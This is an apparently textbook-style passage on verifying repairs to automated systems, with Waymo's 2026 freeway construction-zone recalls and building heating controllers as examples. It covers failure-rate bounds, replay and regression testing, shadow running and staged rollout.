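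After an accident, these tools can sometimes expose a bad design choice. In one group of accidents in Feng and colleagues' study, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 metres per second as stationary because the threshold was 0.99. The code worked as designed, but the tool still found that lowering the threshold to 0.5 prevented the collision. Sun and colleagues' rule against overtaking at a junction also applies whether the decision to overtake came from a coding error or a bad priority.

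An engineer could use the same kind of search for a building by specifying which outcomes count as failures. In the earlier cold-room example, the controller gave comfort a weight of 1. If any morning below 19 °C counts as a failure, a search through the settings in a simulator would show that a weight above 1.5 prevents it. The engineer would still have to check the specification to tell a misspecified objective from a bug.

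## Checking that a repair worked

Raising one threshold can stop a simulated car from braking for a red truck, but operators still have to test how the changed car responds to other trucks and to real red lights. Any repair needs this kind of check, because a symptom that has disappeared may return when the conditions that triggered it recur.

### Why a plausible repair can fail

A repair may remove only one of several causes. If a room is cold both because the valve has jammed and because the controller's objective gives comfort too little weight, freeing the valve alone won't warm the room. Similarly, Waymo's hotfix for school buses could not have stopped a remote agent from giving a car the wrong answer.

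A test can also be too similar to the original failure. An engineer who adjusts a car's software until it stops for one recorded row of cones has shown only that it stops for that row. It may still drive through a row with wider gaps.

Some repairs introduce a new, related fault. Jiang and colleagues retrained the Syracuse office's policy because it cooled the room needlessly in February, but the new version switched the cooling off on a warm afternoon in March.

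When a fault is rare, a useless repair can seem to work. Suppose a controller leaves a room cold on one morning in 20, at random, and a technician replaces a part that had nothing to do with it. The chance of ten warm mornings in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the technician will probably hear no complaints for two working weeks. The chance of having had no cold mornings since the repair falls below 5% only after 59 mornings.

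### How many clean encounters are enough

The same calculation works for any fault that appears at random. Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one encounter, such as one cold morning or one closed lane. The probability of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, engineers rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a run less likely than 5%. The largest value they can't rule out, known as the 95% upper bound, is

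$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a repaired system handles n encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean encounters, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters. If one failure occurs, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same claim takes about 47,000 encounters.

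Showing that a repair made a fault less frequent takes fewer encounters than showing that it eliminated the fault. If the fault used to appear once in 1,000 encounters, 3,000 encounters without it rule out the old rate with about 95% confidence.

Even a large fleet may need a long time to encounter a rare situation often enough to check a repair. Waymo's cars complete about 500,000 paid rides a week. If one ride in 1,000 came to a closed freeway lane (an invented figure), the fleet would need 60 weeks to collect 30,000 encounters.

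The formula assumes that encounters are independent and alike. They aren't independent if 100 cars with the same software pass the same row of cones in one night, because whatever one car does, the others will probably do too. In the worst case, 30,000 encounters at 300 closures count as only 300 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1%.

A similar problem arises when encounters differ from one another. Suppose the fault appears only where a patrol car marks the closure, which happens at one closure in 1,000. Then 3,000 encounters without a failure would include only about three with a patrol car. The $3/n$ approximation is too rough for so few encounters, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate when a patrol car is present. The engineer should therefore count encounters that resemble the original failure separately from the rest.

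### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo changed how its cars handle freeway construction zones in June 2026, but by the autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) give most of the later ones.

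| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter construction zones in Phoenix six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles (26E035) |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
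| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |
| 30 November | Waymo still has no remedy |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's response included better awareness of freeway closures. But in the May incidents, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between cones into a closed lane beside them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of these incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

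In its report to NHTSA, Waymo says the May events happened because its cars wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, a car might swerve away from a slow truck into a lane where people are working. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which the cars ranked clearing the road above staying stopped. Failing to recognise the zone would be a learned-model error if a trained network does the recognising. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven events each cause explains.

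In the first version of the filing that NHTSA published, dated 17 June, Waymo promised extra operating procedures and software that would keep the cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car down when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. These changes address both causes and are also meant to limit the harm if a car enters a zone anyway.

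The November recall counts events from 1 October. If there were none between 25 June and the end of September, the repair appeared to work for 14 weeks. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the new fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which sounds much like the old one. Either the June repair was incomplete, or something had changed since. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the November recall added the sixth.

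Waymo could narrow down the cause by running both the June software and the autumn software on recordings of the autumn events in fifth-generation cars. If both versions enter the closed lane, the June repair was incomplete. If only the autumn version does, a change after June undid the repair or introduced a new fault.

These events also happened in clusters, so each encounter may not be a separate test. Twelve of the 13 events that the June recall lists happened on two dates. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes another cluster, in which three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates it to 5 November, so these were not the three cars of 9 November.

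Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 events in the November recall, but this is weak reassurance with so few events. Even if the events were independent, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 24% on the collision rate, so the record is consistent with a collision in nearly one of every four such events.

### Limits on where the cars drive

Restricting operations is a sensible first response, because it can take effect within hours. But it changes how often a car meets the dangerous situation, and leaves the car's behaviour there as it was. The expected number of incidents is

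$$\text{incidents} = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of encounters and $p$ is the failure rate. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures a week and fails at one in 500, which gives two incidents a week. If the operator keeps the cars away from 90% of the closures, the fleet has one incident every five weeks. The cars still fail at one closure in 500. About 45% of four-week periods would now pass without an incident, although nobody has repaired anything.

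The limits can also fail to prevent some incidents. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the change on 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three cars drove into coned-off roadworks three days later. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo tightened the limits on 10 and 11 November, and that all 4,488 vehicles had the interim measure by then.

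Wilkins calls the change of 6 November a software update, while Infobae and Tiền Phong describe a change in where the cars could operate. If Waymo changed only the operating area, the events of 9 November show that the limits were too loose. If it also changed how the cars recognise cones, those events are evidence against that repair as well. To complicate matters, Waymo finished a separate software update for police hand signals on the same day.

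California's ban covers driverless rides and tests on freeways. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counts the California halt as Waymo's second in the state that year. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Months without a freeway incident would not provide that evidence, since the driverless cars no longer use freeways.

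A regulator can record a temporary measure separately from a permanent repair. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather, and NHTSA (2026) listed the restriction as an interim remedy. All affected vehicles had it by 20 April, the day of the incident.

### Replays, variants and regression tests

On 19 November Waymo also filed a recall for a fault it had already repaired. According to Tiền Phong, a car stopped in May for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead was clear, the car drove on without being waved through and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the command to stop but had not retained it while the officer was out of sight.

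Engineers can start checking a repair by replaying the original failure in simulation, first with the old software and then with the new. If the old software doesn't fail in the replay, the simulation lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the repair worked. If the old software fails and the new software doesn't, the repair works in this one case. Such replays are common in research on simulated cars, but accounts of real deployments rarely describe using one to check a repair. JAXA ran a simulation with Hitomi's faulty thruster table only after losing the satellite.

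The engineer can then create variants by hiding the officer for 2, 5, 10, 20 or 60 seconds, behind a car, a van, a bus or a group of pedestrians, with the officer on any of three corners. This gives 60 tests from one recording. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but the engineer shouldn't use $n = 60$ in the formula for the upper bound, because a list of chosen cases doesn't show how often each occurs on the road.

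The repair may also have broken something that used to work. If the car now keeps obeying a stop command for too long, it will block the junction after the officer has left. Regression tests check for this kind of damage. Here, they would have the officer wave the car on, leave, or hand over to a colleague, and check that the car moves at the right time. Engineers keep these tests and run all of them after every change. In a real deployment, Luo and colleagues wrote such tests for their chiller-plant model and chose new versions mainly by their test scores.

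### Shadow running and gradual release

Recorded failures and invented variants leave out situations that nobody has thought of. To find these, an operator can run the new software in shadow, meaning that it receives live readings and computes commands while the old software still controls the equipment. The operator then examines the moments when their commands differ. Ali and colleagues did this in their hotel, though they were checking a new controller before its first use rather than a repair.

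Shadow running can't show what the new software's commands would have led to, because the old software still controls the equipment. If the old software keeps a car in its lane when the new software would have changed lanes, the next camera image still comes from the original lane. The comparison is therefore most reliable for the first few moments after the commands differ.

The new software should take over in stages, as Zhan and colleagues' did with a server room's cooling units. For a fleet the size of Waymo's, the first stage might be 45 cars, or about 1%. If each car meets two closures a week (again an invented figure), operators get 90 encounters a week and need just over three weeks to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Comparing these cars with the rest of the fleet during the same weeks also avoids confusing the effect of the software with that of the weather.

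Waymo installed its June software over 13 days and began resuming freeway driving four days before the last car had it. The rollout was a staged release only if someone could have stopped it partway through. The filing gives the rollout dates but not whether results from the first cars affected when Waymo updated the rest.

Operators should decide what would stop it before they begin. Otherwise each new incident invites a debate about whether it really counts. Suppose a fault used to occur once in 1,000 encounters, and a successful repair would make it ten times rarer. The operator watches 3,000 encounters:

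| Rule | Chance of stopping if the repair failed | Chance of stopping if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first event | 95% | 26% |
| Stop at the second event | 80% | 4% |

For a heating controller, the second rule may be the better choice, because an unnecessary rollback wastes time and the fault causes only discomfort. Where people are working in the road, a false alarm does much less harm than a missed failure. Waymo's June filing mentions no stop rule. If Waymo had decided in June to suspend freeway driving at the first recurrence, and had learned of each event promptly, it would probably have prevented several of the autumn events.

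The fault itself should trigger the rule. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure could stay the same while cars repeatedly enter closed lanes, as long as they hit nobody. Waymo's engineers noticed the school-bus problem in October 2025 because they were looking at cases of cars passing buses. Such monitoring can also show that a repair has failed, as the later recall query on the school buses suggests.

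### Which check suits which fault

After fixing a sign error, the engineer tests the direction of the response. A reversed wire reverses every command, so one clear response in the right direction rules it out. The engineer raises the heating command, waits until any inverse response is over and checks that the air gets warmer. He then lowers the command and checks that the air gets colder, because a sign error can affect only one direction. Hitomi's thruster table, for example, worked for positive requests and failed for negative ones. If a loose connector may have caused the reversal, he should repeat the test after moving the cable.

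To check a repair to a learned model, the engineer has to test it under new conditions. This means setting aside some data before retraining and choosing data that differ from the rest. In the Syracuse office, a random sample of the new winter data would have contained no warm days, so the policy that failed in March could have passed. The warmest and coldest days on record would have been a better test. The engineer should also repeat the test of how the model's forecast responds to a changed command.

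After a change to the objective, the engineer has to search for new unintended behaviour. Suppose a car estimates the probability $q$ that some cones mark a closed lane. Its planner gives a penalty of 3 to braking hard and a penalty of $Z$ to entering a closed lane, so it brakes when

$$qZ > 3$$

With $Z$ at 4, the car brakes only if $q$ is above 0.75, and it sometimes drives into roadworks. The designers raise $Z$ to 30, and the car now brakes whenever $q$ is above 0.1. It stops for every recorded closure, but it also brakes hard at 65 mph for a single cone that has fallen off a truck. The car used to drive on in that case because $q$ is only 0.2.

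Replaying recordings of closed lanes won't show how the repair changed the car's behaviour on open roads, because every recording contains a real closure. The engineer can find those changes by running the old and new objectives on thousands of hours of ordinary driving and examining the moments when the commands differ. For a heating controller, the engineer can run both objectives on a year of old records. If giving comfort more weight now causes the building to be heated on Sundays, the engineer will see this in the list of changed commands before it shows up on the bill.
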